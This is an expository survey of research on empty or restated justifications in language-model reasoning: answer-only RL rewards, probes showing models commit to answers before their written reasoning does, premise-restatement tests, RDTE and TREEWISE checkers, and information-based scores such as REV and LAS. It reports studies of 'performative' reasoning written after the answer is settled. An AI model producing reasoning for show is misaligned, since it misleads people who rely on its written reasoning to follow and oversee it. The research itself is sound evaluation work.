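Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, two solutions with the same answer earn the same reward, even if one includes ten steps that only repeat the question. Training then does not discourage those steps.

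*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers stay relevant, say what they have evidence for, say no more than they need to, and speak clearly. Rewarding correct answers tends to encourage relevance and accuracy, because irrelevant or false steps can lead to wrong answers. It does much less to encourage brevity and clarity. The paper offers this as an interpretation and notes that real training is more complicated. DeepSeek-R1's reward, for instance, had several components.

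An experiment in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives the idea some support. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12,000 math problems. Standard reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy from 63.0% to 65.8% and made its solutions 3.4% longer. When the reward also favored shorter correct solutions, their length fell by 34.9% and accuracy rose to 67.0%.

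Besides using a different reward, the second run started its attempts from points where an existing solution had begun to repeat itself. But a third run, which used the brevity reward with starting points at fixed intervals, cut the length by 37.4% and kept accuracy at 63.2%, so the brevity reward probably accounts for most of the shortening. The experiment tested only one fairly small model. It counted tokens of every kind, so it cannot show how much of the removed text was restatement. The model was also already wordy when the training began, so the experiment shows only that a reward for answers left existing wordiness in place.

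Training that checks only answers can also let the reasoning get worse in other ways. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports an audit of medical models that learned from another model's chains of thought. Their answers improved while their written reasoning deteriorated, and the reasoning was noisier even when the answers were correct both before and after training. A diagnosis is a short label, and a model can often reach the right one despite mistakes about individual symptoms or tests. The audit concerns errors more than repetition, but it points to the same gap in what training checks.

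Rewards for final answers cannot explain the older cases. Nobody trained Entailer's model or the CoS-E crowdworkers by reinforcement learning, and both produced near-tautologies.

### Settling on an answer early

A reasoning model can also effectively settle on an answer after a few lines, before its written reasoning has reached one. It then writes the rest with that answer already in place, much as if the answer had been in the prompt.

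To find out when this happens, researchers try to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning. In *forced answering*, they cut the text off and prompt the model to answer immediately. They can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with a monitor, a separate language model that reads the text so far and identifies the answer it has reached, or reports that there isn't one yet. When the probe identifies the final answer long before the monitor does, the information was present in the model before it appeared in the text.

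They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large open models from 2025, on two multiple-choice exams. MMLU covers many school and university subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were already accurate near the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started near chance and improved gradually.

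The researchers summarized the difference in a performativity score,

$$\text{performativity} = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\,\right|$$

where each Δ is the rate at which a method's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning, averaged over intervals of 5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, 0.435 against 0.227.

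A score of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's, because the probe had little left to gain. It does not mean that 41.7% of the steps were for show. The score can also miss early commitment. If a probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the two curves would have the same slope and the score would be zero.

One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order." The probe had over 90% confidence in one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. This reasoning is repetitive but not quite a near-tautology, because going through the options can give a reader reasons to reject the wrong ones. Early commitment is better evidence of when the model had its answer than of how good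 its written reasons were.

Min and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning comes after it has reached its answer. They made each model answer partway through its reasoning to find the earliest step at which that answer matched its final one. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

That is an upper estimate of the redundant share. The count begins at the first match, even if the model would have given a different answer a few steps later. On a multiple-choice test, the first match can also be a lucky guess. Because the researchers got these answers by interrupting the model, the tokens they counted may include the model's first written derivation of the answer, which a reader would want.

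Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, used a method less sensitive to luck. They sampled 128 forced answers after each line of reasoning and tracked the share that were correct. For some questions, though not typical ones, this share stopped changing within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. They also used a related signal to stop the reasoning automatically, which reduced token use by 12% to 22% on two math benchmarks without losing accuracy.

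### Uninformative to a reader, useful to the model

A reasoning step can help a model reach its answer even if readers learn nothing from it. A model can also write a clear, informative explanation of an answer that was already fixed before the explanation began. Judging whether a restatement is wasted therefore requires checking both what readers learn from it and how removing it affects the answer.

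In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had six reasoning models solve 100 programming tasks in numbered steps, and 21 graduate students judged whether each step was essential. One common fault was redundancy, which included repeating information from the task and describing the plan again. In one task, the program had to generate random strings until one matched a pattern. After laying out a complete solution, a model summarized its structure, repeated the required imports and went through the example in the task.

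The reported frequency of redundancy is 23.33% of problematic cases, though the figures fit 140 of all 600 solutions. On average, more than 90% of steps were still essential for five of the six models, and about 80% were for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also asked for numbered steps, which may encourage opening and closing summaries.

Xue and colleagues tested what the models needed by having them redo tasks they had solved, using fewer steps. On standard tasks, cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm. On hard tasks, most of the models failed after a cut of only 10%, but this result is uncertain because the sample had only 14 hard tasks and each model had solved between two and five of them. The experiment also limited the number of steps without specifying which ones to drop. In one failure, the shortened plan left out reading the input file and writing the output file, neither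 of which was a restatement.

Min and colleagues targeted repetition more precisely by training a small model to recognize steps that add nothing to the preceding one. They stopped the reasoning when such steps appeared and the answer had also become stable, which removed 26.2% of the tokens on average while preserving accuracy. A language model that graded the reasoning gave the shortened versions slightly higher marks for justification (54.8 against 51.8 out of 100) and slightly lower marks for completeness (64.8 against 67.6). Much of the removed text was therefore of little use to the model or a reader. Shortening the reasoning more crudely, with a word limit in the prompt, reduced average accuracy from 81.7% to 54.3% for one of the stronger models.

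Some restatement may also be useful. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. Restating a question may also help because most language models process text from left to right, and so process the question's opening words without information about how it ends. In a restatement, those words come after the whole question, and the model can process them in light of it. A restatement can also pick out the relevant details of a long problem and place them close to where the model will use them.

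These benefits follow from how the models work, but the coding and early-stopping experiments don't establish them, because neither isolated restatements of the question. A direct test would compare three versions of the same reasoning: one with the restatement, one without it, and one with meaningless text of the same length in its place. If the restatement and the meaningless text improved the results equally, the gain would come from the extra computation. If only the restatement helped, its content would matter.

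Checking an answer is different from restating it, although both count equally as post-answer tokens. Suppose a model solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 5. Adding "so the value of x is 5" restates the result, while adding "3 × 5 + 5 = 20" gives the reader a new reason to accept it.

Checks also sometimes change the answer. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that stops the reasoning as soon as the model is highly confident in its current answer. The answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases, and in 42.4% of those the model would have corrected it if it had continued. Continuing also sometimes leads models to change a right answer to a wrong one.

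In the MMLU reasoning that Boppana and colleagues examined, phrases that signal a change of mind appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% otherwise. This suggests that such phrases often reflect real uncertainty. For example, one question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. After DeepSeek-R1 had gone through the options, the probe gave 90% confidence to the answer that would be correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

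## Detecting restatement by comparing and removing premises

A reader or checking program has only the finished justification to work with, whatever led the model to restate its claim. Entailment classifiers, the obvious tool for checking a justification, miss restatement. They predict whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, and every claim follows from itself.

Weir and colleagues reprint a typical prompt for this job from an earlier dataset, BaRDa. The model is told to judge only whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, as Entailer's crowdworkers were. In the prompt's example, "dogs can fly" follows from "dogs are birds" and "birds can fly". This is a sensible way to separate bad reasoning from bad facts, but a conclusion also follows from a premise that restates it, so a more accurate classifier would accept the restatement with more confidence.

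### Four tests on the armor example

Four tests can help detect a premise that restates the hypothesis. From least to most demanding, they are measuring how similar each premise is to the hypothesis, checking whether the two entail each other, removing each premise in turn to see what it contributes, and asking whether the premises are easier to establish than the hypothesis. The table shows these tests applied by hand to four justifications for "a suit of armor conducts electricity."

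| Justification | Highest word overlap | Is a premise equivalent to the hypothesis? | Is one premise enough by itself? | Is every needed premise easier to establish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts electricity | 0.40 | No | No | Yes |
| Electricity can pass through armor, and armor is worn by knights | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armor is a conductor, and a conductor is anything that conducts electricity | 0.40 | Yes | No | No |
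| Metal conducts electricity, and a suit of armor conducts electricity | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No |

Word overlap is the number of content words that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct content words in the pair. The paraphrase "Electricity can pass through armor" shares "electricity" and "armor" with the hypothesis, out of five distinct words, so it scores 0.40. "Metal conducts electricity," from the good argument, also scores 0.40. The measure therefore detects the word-for-word repeat but doesn't distinguish the good argument from the paraphrase. It also gives 0.80 to "a suit of armor never conducts electricity," which contradicts the hypothesis.

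Most current systems compare *embeddings* instead, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where u and v are the two embeddings and a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Embeddings can match sentences with few words in common, such as "armor is not an electrical insulator" and the hypothesis. They still raise false alarms when a small change in wording matters, as it does in Entailer's proof about the jacuzzi.

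Testing whether the premise and the claim entail each other catches equivalent premises such as "armor is a conductor", which word overlap misses. It also wrongly flags equivalent premises that make a claim easier to check. For example, 4,731 is divisible by 3 because its digits add up to 15, a multiple of 3. A number is a multiple of 3 exactly when its digit sum is, so the test would flag this premise, even though adding four digits is easier than dividing.

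The test misses restatements that include something extra. "A suit of armor conducts electricity and weighs about 20 kilograms" entails the hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not entail the claim about weight. Splitting compound premises before testing them would catch this restatement, but not "a suit of armor conducts electricity very well", which is slightly stronger than the hypothesis and just as open to doubt.

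Removing the premise about knights from the second argument in the table doesn't weaken it, but removing the premise about electricity leaves the conclusion without support. When an argument depends entirely on one premise, there is reason to suspect that the premise restates the conclusion, though it may also be good evidence. For example, "A museum ran a current through this suit of armor" would be enough on its own, and adding a remark about knights would not weaken the argument.

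The removal test doesn't catch the conductor argument. If a program uses only what the premises state, removing either premise breaks the argument, as it does with the metal argument. If the program can fill gaps from background knowledge, "armor is a conductor" is enough by itself, but so is "armor is made of metal". Either way, the test gives the same result for the good argument and the bad one. Removing one premise at a time can also mislead when two premises both paraphrase the hypothesis, because each looks dispensable while the other is still there.

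**Ease of establishing.** Another test is whether the premises are easier to establish than the hypothesis. It separates all three bad arguments in the table from the good one, but only if it is applied to every premise the inference needs. Otherwise filler would pass, because it is easy to establish that knights wore armor.

This test wrongly flags explanations of facts that nobody doubts. For example, free electrons explain why a suit of armor conducts electricity, but their existence is harder to establish than the conductivity, which anyone can check with a battery and a bulb. The test misses restatements when it is automated badly. A program that used a model's confidence to measure how easy a premise is to establish would pass any paraphrase that the model was too confident in, as in the wooden table example. It is better to ask how someone would find out whether the premise is true.

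The last test requires a person or a capable model, so it is best used to decide whether the premises flagged by the easier tests restate the conclusion.

### A scoring guide with a rule for restatement

The guidelines for RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment) limit a decomposition to 2 out of 5 if a premise restates the conclusion. RDTE is a dataset of about 1,000 decompositions that Weir and colleagues scored by hand. They borrowed its criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument, in which good premises are relevant, acceptable and sufficient for the conclusion. Annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance and redundancy, then score the whole decomposition using more than 30 conditions, most of which set a maximum score.

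Under the guidelines, a premise is *irrelevant* if, considered in isolation, it could be removed without changing how well the conclusion is supported. It is *redundant* if removing it makes no difference while the other premises are present. In one worked example, the premises are that a suit of armor is made of iron, that iron is a metal, and that conductivity is measured in siemens per meter. The premise about conductivity gets 1 for relevance. In another, the hypothesis is that the Moon and Earth are two objects, and the premises are that Earth is an object, planets are objects, and the Moon is an object. The premise about planets gets 2 for redundancy because the first premise already covers Earth, but the decomposition still gets 4 overall.

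A restated conclusion fits neither definition. The last justification in the table has two premises, "metal conducts electricity" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity", and the second restates the conclusion. Removing the restatement leaves no argument, so the restatement is relevant and necessary. Removing the metal premise changes nothing, so that premise is redundant by the removal definition. Yet in the worked example for language models, the restatement gets the low redundancy score. This is consistent with the prompt, which also counts restating the hypothesis as complete redundancy.

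The guidelines for human annotators differ, at least on science questions. If a premise restates the whole conclusion, the annotator ticks a separate box and leaves the redundancy score unchanged. The cap of 2, with its exception for links in wording, then applies to the overall score. The knights argument would get a low score even without this cap, because another condition sets a maximum of 3 when only one premise remains after the weak ones are removed.

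Premises may restate the question, especially to cite evidence. If a question mentions that someone rubbed two sticks together, a premise can repeat that fact, since the reader already accepts it. But a decomposition that only repeats facts from the question will usually score no higher than 3.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the decompositions in 2023 or early 2024, 267 of them for science questions and 775 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The hypotheses included correct answers, intermediate claims on the way to correct answers, and the most tempting wrong answers. Four of the researchers scored the decompositions, and each decomposition received two scores. Only 27% earned a 4 or 5, which the researchers treated as good. At least one irrelevant premise appeared in 49% of the decompositions, and at least one redundant premise appeared in 36%.

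The 36% is not a rate of near-tautologies. In one worked example, the premise "the Earth has mass" is fully redundant because another premise states that the Moon and Earth both have mass, and neither premise repeats the conclusion. On the science questions, a restated conclusion might not count toward the 36%, because annotators had a separate box for it. Weir and colleagues do not report how often annotators ticked it.

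### Agreement and detection scores

The detailed conditions seem to have made judgments more consistent. RDTE's annotators agreed on 79% of items before discussing their disagreements, compared with 70% for the annotations of Entailer's proofs and 61% for a similar set of decompositions by GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for RDTE and 0.34 and 0.31 for the older sets.

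Some of the improvement probably comes from the annotators. The RDTE annotators wrote the guidelines together after working through several examples, whereas crowdworkers labeled Entailer's proofs. Most of the remaining RDTE disagreements were oversights, such as forgetting one of the conditions. Annotators of the older sets were also more lenient. They accepted most of the decompositions, and Weir and colleagues found many redundant, irrelevant and fallacious arguments among them.

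They then tested how well automatic checkers could pick out the good decompositions in RDTE. Their measure combines *precision*, the share of accepted decompositions that are good, with *recall*, the share of good decompositions that the checker accepts:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The formula gives more weight to precision, because a search that accepts one bad step may build many more on it. If 27% of the items are good, a checker that accepts everything scores about 32 out of 100.

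| Checker | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the BaRDa prompt | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| Entailer's own model | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with the RDTE guide and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's RDTE scores | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

More than half of the science decompositions that Entailer's model accepted were bad by the RDTE standard. The best checker was RoBERTa, which the researchers trained on thousands of judgments from GPT-4, a much larger model. Even so, about a third of what it accepted was bad, and it rejected 43% of the good decompositions.

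Results depend heavily on the choice of standard. GPT-4 with the BaRDa prompt scored 83 on BaRDa's own test items and only 44 on the RDTE science items. Part of this gap arises because BaRDa has a larger share of good items, which makes high precision easier to reach. That difference has less effect on the reverse comparison, in which GPT-4, given the RDTE guide and examples, accepted only 46% of the BaRDa items that the original annotators had approved. The scores cover every kind of fault, so a checker could do well on RDTE and still miss most restatements.

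### Filtering proofs in TREEWISE

Weir and colleagues used the trained checkers in TREEWISE, a proof-search system that builds on NELLIE and, like NELLIE, requires outside support for every leaf. TREEWISE first looks for a document that entails the hypothesis. If it finds none, a language model writes about 40 candidate decompositions, drawing partly on inferences from retrieved documents. The prompt for those inferences includes a warning against simply restating the hypothesis. The checkers then filter the candidates, and the search continues with the premises of those that remain.

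Before decomposing a hypothesis, TREEWISE compares its embedding with those of hypotheses it has already considered. If the cosine similarity with an earlier hypothesis is 0.9 or higher, it treats the two as paraphrases and links the new one to the existing proof attempts. This check was meant to save time, because NELLIE often tried to prove the same claim in several wordings.

Merging should also limit the benefit of restating a hypothesis as a premise. If "electricity can pass through armor" scored at least 0.9 against the original hypothesis, it would share that hypothesis's proofs and depend on the same evidence. Below 0.9, TREEWISE would treat it as a new claim and use part of its limited search budget on it, but the premise would still need outside support.

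The researchers compared TREEWISE with an otherwise identical version that used ordinary checkers in place of the trained ones. On 340 science questions with a curated collection of facts, the trained checkers raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2%, or about 22 more correct answers. With Wikipedia as the source, they raised it from 69.0% to 73.2% on the same questions and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA.

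The proofs also improved by the researchers' measure. GPT-4 scored every step under the RDTE guide, and the lowest-scoring step determined the tree's score. On the science questions with curated facts, the average rose from 71.6 to 75.2. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the checkers were trained on GPT-4's judgments under the same guide, so trees that pass them should score well with GPT-4.

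Both gains cover all the faults together, including false premises, irrelevant premises and missing steps. The comparison does not test the rule against restatement separately, so it does not measure how much of the improvement came from removing near-tautologies.

### Labels for empty explanations

Many explanations are ordinary prose with no separate premises to compare or remove. Some researchers have therefore asked graders to label empty justification directly. *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) defines eight kinds of flaw in model explanations, including "lack justification", which covers "just stating the final answer without any proper or informative justification".

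They collected explanations from four 2023 models and had GPT-4 write critiques, each naming the most serious flaw, if there was one. Among the critiques of wrong answers to commonsense questions, crowdworkers rated some as good. In these, lack of justification was the main flaw about 1% of the time for explanations from both GPT-4 and Llama2-70B. Misunderstanding the question or the options was far more common, at 52% for GPT-4 and 56% for Llama2-70B. In one explanation that lacked justification, Llama2-70B said only that the correct answer would describe how to open a bolt with a tool.

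These figures probably understate how often the explanations were empty. Each critique names only one flaw, and an explanation of a wrong answer usually has a more obvious flaw than emptiness. Graders may also accept a near-restatement as adequate. One question asked for the correct order of levels in an organism, from cell to organ system. Llama2-70B chose the option that listed cell, tissue, organ and organ system, and its explanation only repeated that order and said that it runs from smallest to largest.

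Gu and colleagues trained two smaller models to write critiques. The larger one found no flaw in this explanation and scored it 5 out of 5, which Gu and colleagues present as the correct score. That is defensible, since there may be little simpler to say about a sequence that students memorize. The smaller one scored the explanation 2 for incorrect information, but its correction listed the same four levels in the same order.

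A more recent rubric covers a wider range of empty reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatternEval, a set of 2,415 prompts that combine text with images. It tests for four faults, including *performative reasoning*, which looks like analysis but adds no valid support for the conclusion. The grading model's instructions list merely restating the question or conclusion as a typical sign. In one example, a user asks which button submits a form, and the response cites the interface layout, the meaning of the buttons and the path of operation before choosing the lower-right one. A useful answer would mention that the button reads "Submit".

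The researchers tested 25 models, each with its thinking mode on and off, and graded only the final response. On average, 4.72% of responses contained performative reasoning, but the average falls to about 2.4% without two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and GPT-5 Nano. Qwen3.5-0.8B's rate was 36.81% without thinking and 47.83% with it, while GPT-5 Nano's was 28.20% without thinking and 11.20% with it. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was close to 1% in both modes, and GPT-5.5's fell from 4.00% without thinking to 0.46% with it.

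These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose prompts that tend to provoke the faults, which should raise the numbers. A grading rule lowers them, because the grader counts empty analysis as leakage if it is part of a train of thought that has leaked into the response. The label also covers more than restatement, since it includes evidence that is real but doesn't support the conclusion.

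Graders are much less accurate at identifying performative reasoning than leaked reasoning. On 2,500 human-labeled responses, nine grading setups had F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, of 90.2% to 95.3% for leaked reasoning but 41.8% to 64.5% for performative reasoning. About half of the responses that one grader, Hy3, flagged as performative were correctly flagged, and it found 57% of those that people had flagged. When the true rate is near 1%, a few false positives could make up most of the count, so small differences between the strongest models mean little.

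An imperfect detector can still be useful in training. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with its thinking mode off. When they rewarded only correct answers, the rate of performative reasoning rose from 15.90% to 17.25%. When they also penalized the four faults, it fell to 12.05% with about the same accuracy. These results fit the idea that rewarding final answers doesn't discourage empty reasoning. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and one of the models that labeled the reward model's training data also graded the results.

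### Circular arguments in fallacy benchmarks

Fallacy benchmarks test whether a model can recognize bad arguments, and many include circular reasoning or begging the question. Their overall scores combine results for all the fallacies, so those scores are weak evidence of how well a model recognizes circular arguments.

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tested how well six models could sort short arguments, mostly from educational websites, into 13 types of fallacy. Given only the names of the types, the models were right between 55.8% and 62.7% of the time. GPT-4o reached 73.2% when the prompt also included typical patterns for each type, which another model had extracted from labeled examples.

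Classification is difficult partly because the boundaries between fallacy types are unclear. One extracted pattern describes loaded questions, such as "Have you stopped X?", as "assuming what is to be proven", which is the usual definition of begging the question. But the pattern belongs to the dataset's intentional fallacy category, which also includes moving the goalposts and shifting the burden of proof. A model can therefore notice that an argument assumes its conclusion and still be marked wrong.

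In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose among 232 types of fallacy. Breaking each definition into yes-or-no questions improved the results by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 3.4% for GPT-4o. The test used one example of each type, so a separate result for circular reasoning would rest on a single argument, or a few if several types count as circular.

Detecting a fallacy is a different task from naming its type, and it is closer to what a checker of justifications has to do. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, tested nine models on both tasks, using 502 humorous Reddit posts with subtle logical errors. Reasoning models were generally better at naming the type, but when they only had to detect a fallacy, they often overanalyzed sound statements and reported errors that weren't there. Begging the question was one of the 14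 labels, but three others made up 79.7% of the dataset.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for circular arguments, though it measures resistance to these arguments rather than detection of them. Each model first answered a factual question, then was shown a false claim about it without support. If the model had answered correctly and did not accept the bare claim, it faced up to three rounds of fallacious argument for it. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer in 96.74% of cases after three rounds of circular argument, GPT-4 in 77.47% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 52.75%. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

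Larger models did better within the Llama 3.1 family, with the rate rising from 57.94% for the smallest to 89.35% for the largest. The rate also depended heavily on the questions, since the smallest model reached 92.12% on a second set.

A purely circular argument offers no reason beyond the bare claim, which these models had already resisted, so in principle it should not have changed their answers. However, the language models that wrote the arguments could draw on both real and invented facts, and many of the circular arguments may have included some. The test also has no comparison in which a model is given the bare claim three times. Some of the failures could therefore come from the invented facts or from persistence. A model that keeps its answer has not necessarily detected the circularity, because it may just be confident of the fact.

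## Measuring how much new information a justification adds

Detectors can sort justifications into acceptable and empty ones. A score for how much a justification adds would also make it possible to compare two acceptable ones, but defining it raises an old puzzle, because the premises of any valid deduction already contain the conclusion. The metal argument for the suit of armor adds no more to its premises than a restatement does, so it is not obvious why the restatement is worse.

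### The scandal of deduction

The standard theory of semantic information measures a statement by the possibilities it rules out. The less probable a statement is, the more information it carries:

$$\text{information}(P) = -\log_2 \Pr(P)$$

The statement that a fair coin landed heads carries one bit of information, while a statement that is certain to be true carries none. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D’Agostino and Floridi, 2009) explains why, by this measure, no valid inference can add information. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true" is a logical truth, and logical truths are certain. A proof of the Pythagorean theorem therefore adds no more information to its axioms than a paraphrase adds to the original sentence.

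In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction." He argued that deduction must give people new information in some sense, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

Carl Hempel had earlier suggested that a theorem can be psychologically new, because people don't notice everything their assumptions imply, but never objectively new. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation people could see what follows from what just by looking. A truth table comes close to this, since it lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements in an argument. But each extra simple statement doubles the number of rows, so ten statements need 1,024 rows and 100 need more than 10^30.

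Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information is the standard kind. Deduction never increases it, and no method can always compute it. Surface information is computable, and it grows when an inference brings new individuals into the argument. This distinction left out propositional logic, the logic of "and," "or," "not" and "if," which Hintikka considered uninformative because a mechanical procedure can settle any question in it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that such a procedure is of little use if it takes too long, and a widely accepted conjecture implies that every general procedure for propositional logic sometimes takes too long.

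D'Agostino and Floridi's alternative depends on *virtual information*, which a reasoner temporarily supposes although the premises do not contain it. For example, someone might know that a suit of armor is either steel or bronze, that it conducts if it is steel, and that it conducts if it is bronze. To conclude that it conducts, they suppose first that it is steel and then that it is bronze, and get the same result both times. On D'Agostino and Floridi's account, a deduction is informative if every proof of it needs such suppositions, and it is more informative the more deeply they have to be nested.

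This helps explain the value of a long proof, but the metal argument needs no suppositions, so by this strict standard it is as uninformative as the restatement. The two can still differ for a reader, who may know both metal premises without having put them together. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes the ideal reasoner of the standard theory as a limit that real reasoners approach as their computational resources grow. A measure of new information for real readers has to specify what reasoning those readers can do.

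### What a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their opening example is an encrypted message. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the encrypted text reveals as much about the sender's plans as the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But anyone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted text. Decryption therefore creates *usable information*, even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

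A proof can also make a conclusion easier to check. The number 8,051 already determines whether it is prime, so no explanation can add information in Shannon's sense. But the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97 lets anyone who can multiply see that it isn't prime.

To define usable information, Xu and colleagues choose a class V of models that stand in for the reader. They first measure how uncertain the best model in the class remains about an answer Y after reading a text X:

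$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to the actual answer y after reading x. The negative logarithm is the model's surprise at that answer, 𝔼 averages the surprise over many examples, and "inf" selects the model that makes the average as low as possible. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with reading nothing (∅):

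$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible function, the result equals Shannon's measure. The average can't be negative, because a model in V can always ignore the text, but the value for a single example can be. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a sign that the model would have done better without the input.

Usable information explains how a valid proof can add something, but not why a restatement is worse. Consider the explanation "8,051 is not prime because it has divisors other than 1 and itself." A model trained on accurate explanations learns to predict the answer from sentences like this one, at least as easily as from the factorization. A person who doubted the claim would not rely on the sentence in the same way. A useful score therefore has to subtract the part that comes just from giving away the answer.

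### Simulatability, RQ and LAS

Some scores for free-text rationales use accuracy instead of bits. *Simulatability* is how much better an observer can predict a model's answer after reading its rationale. The observer may be a person or another model. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) uses a variant in which the observer predicts the correct answer rather than the model's. Later papers call it RQ, for "rationale quality":

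$$\text{RQ} = \text{accuracy}(\text{question} + \text{rationale}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{question})$$

Sun and colleagues calculated this score for rationales that models had written after seeing only the question. The observer answered 57.0% of commonsense questions correctly without a rationale. Its accuracy fell to 43.9% with rationales from a model trained on CoS-E and to 44.6% with those from a model trained on ECQA. The score can therefore detect misleading rationales, but it should also be very high for a sentence that states the correct answer.

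Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for *label leakage*, in which a rationale gives away the answer. They show the observer the rationale without the question. If the observer can still predict the model's answer, the rationale counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and give the two groups equal weight:

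$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 raise it by 10 points. The ordinary average is 37 points, while LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is 25. Equal weighting keeps the larger group from dominating, but it doesn't separate restatements from good explanations within the leaking group.

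Hase and colleagues did not consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, a set of explanations of whether one sentence entails another. The metal argument would also leak, because a reader could guess the answer from its premises alone. But their measure treats restatements the same way. One question asked what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and a model explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." This explanation leaked but still received the highest possible score for a single example.

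### Subtracting a vacuous rationale

Chen and colleagues subtract the restatement directly in their score, REV. For each question and answer, an automatic system writes a vacuous rationale b that only joins the two. One evaluator learns to predict the answer y from b alone, and another learns to predict it from b together with the real rationale r. The score compares their probabilities:

$$\text{REV} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid r, b)}{p(y \mid b)}$$

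If the vacuous baseline gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the rationale raises it to 0.9, the gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. A rationale that only repeats the baseline should leave the probability at 0.5, for a gain of 0 bits. A misleading rationale that lowers it to 0.25 has a gain of −1 bit.

The subtraction barely separates good explanations from empty ones when the baseline already gives the answer a high probability. If that probability is 0.99, even an excellent rationale can raise it only to 1, a gain of 0.014 bits.

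Chen and colleagues found that human-written ECQA rationales averaged 0.79, while vacuous ones scored low, as intended. Human-written rationales averaged 0.24 in CoS-E and only 0.08 in e-SNLI. The researchers attribute the e-SNLI result to formulaic explanations such as "A implies B," though the ceiling may also have contributed. Their vacuous baseline for e-SNLI stated the answer itself, which is whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.

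Near-restatements can also score above zero. When asked where old pictures are kept, a model wrote that an attic is a place where old pictures are kept, which scored 0.34. A human-written explanation that people can eat hot dogs at a baseball stadium, and that they have a ticket when they go there, scored 0.32. When asked what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day, the model answered "get tired," and its rationale said, in garbled wording, that getting tired was likely if you do housework all day. That rationale scored 1.36, well above the average for human-written rationales.

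### Removing the leaked answer

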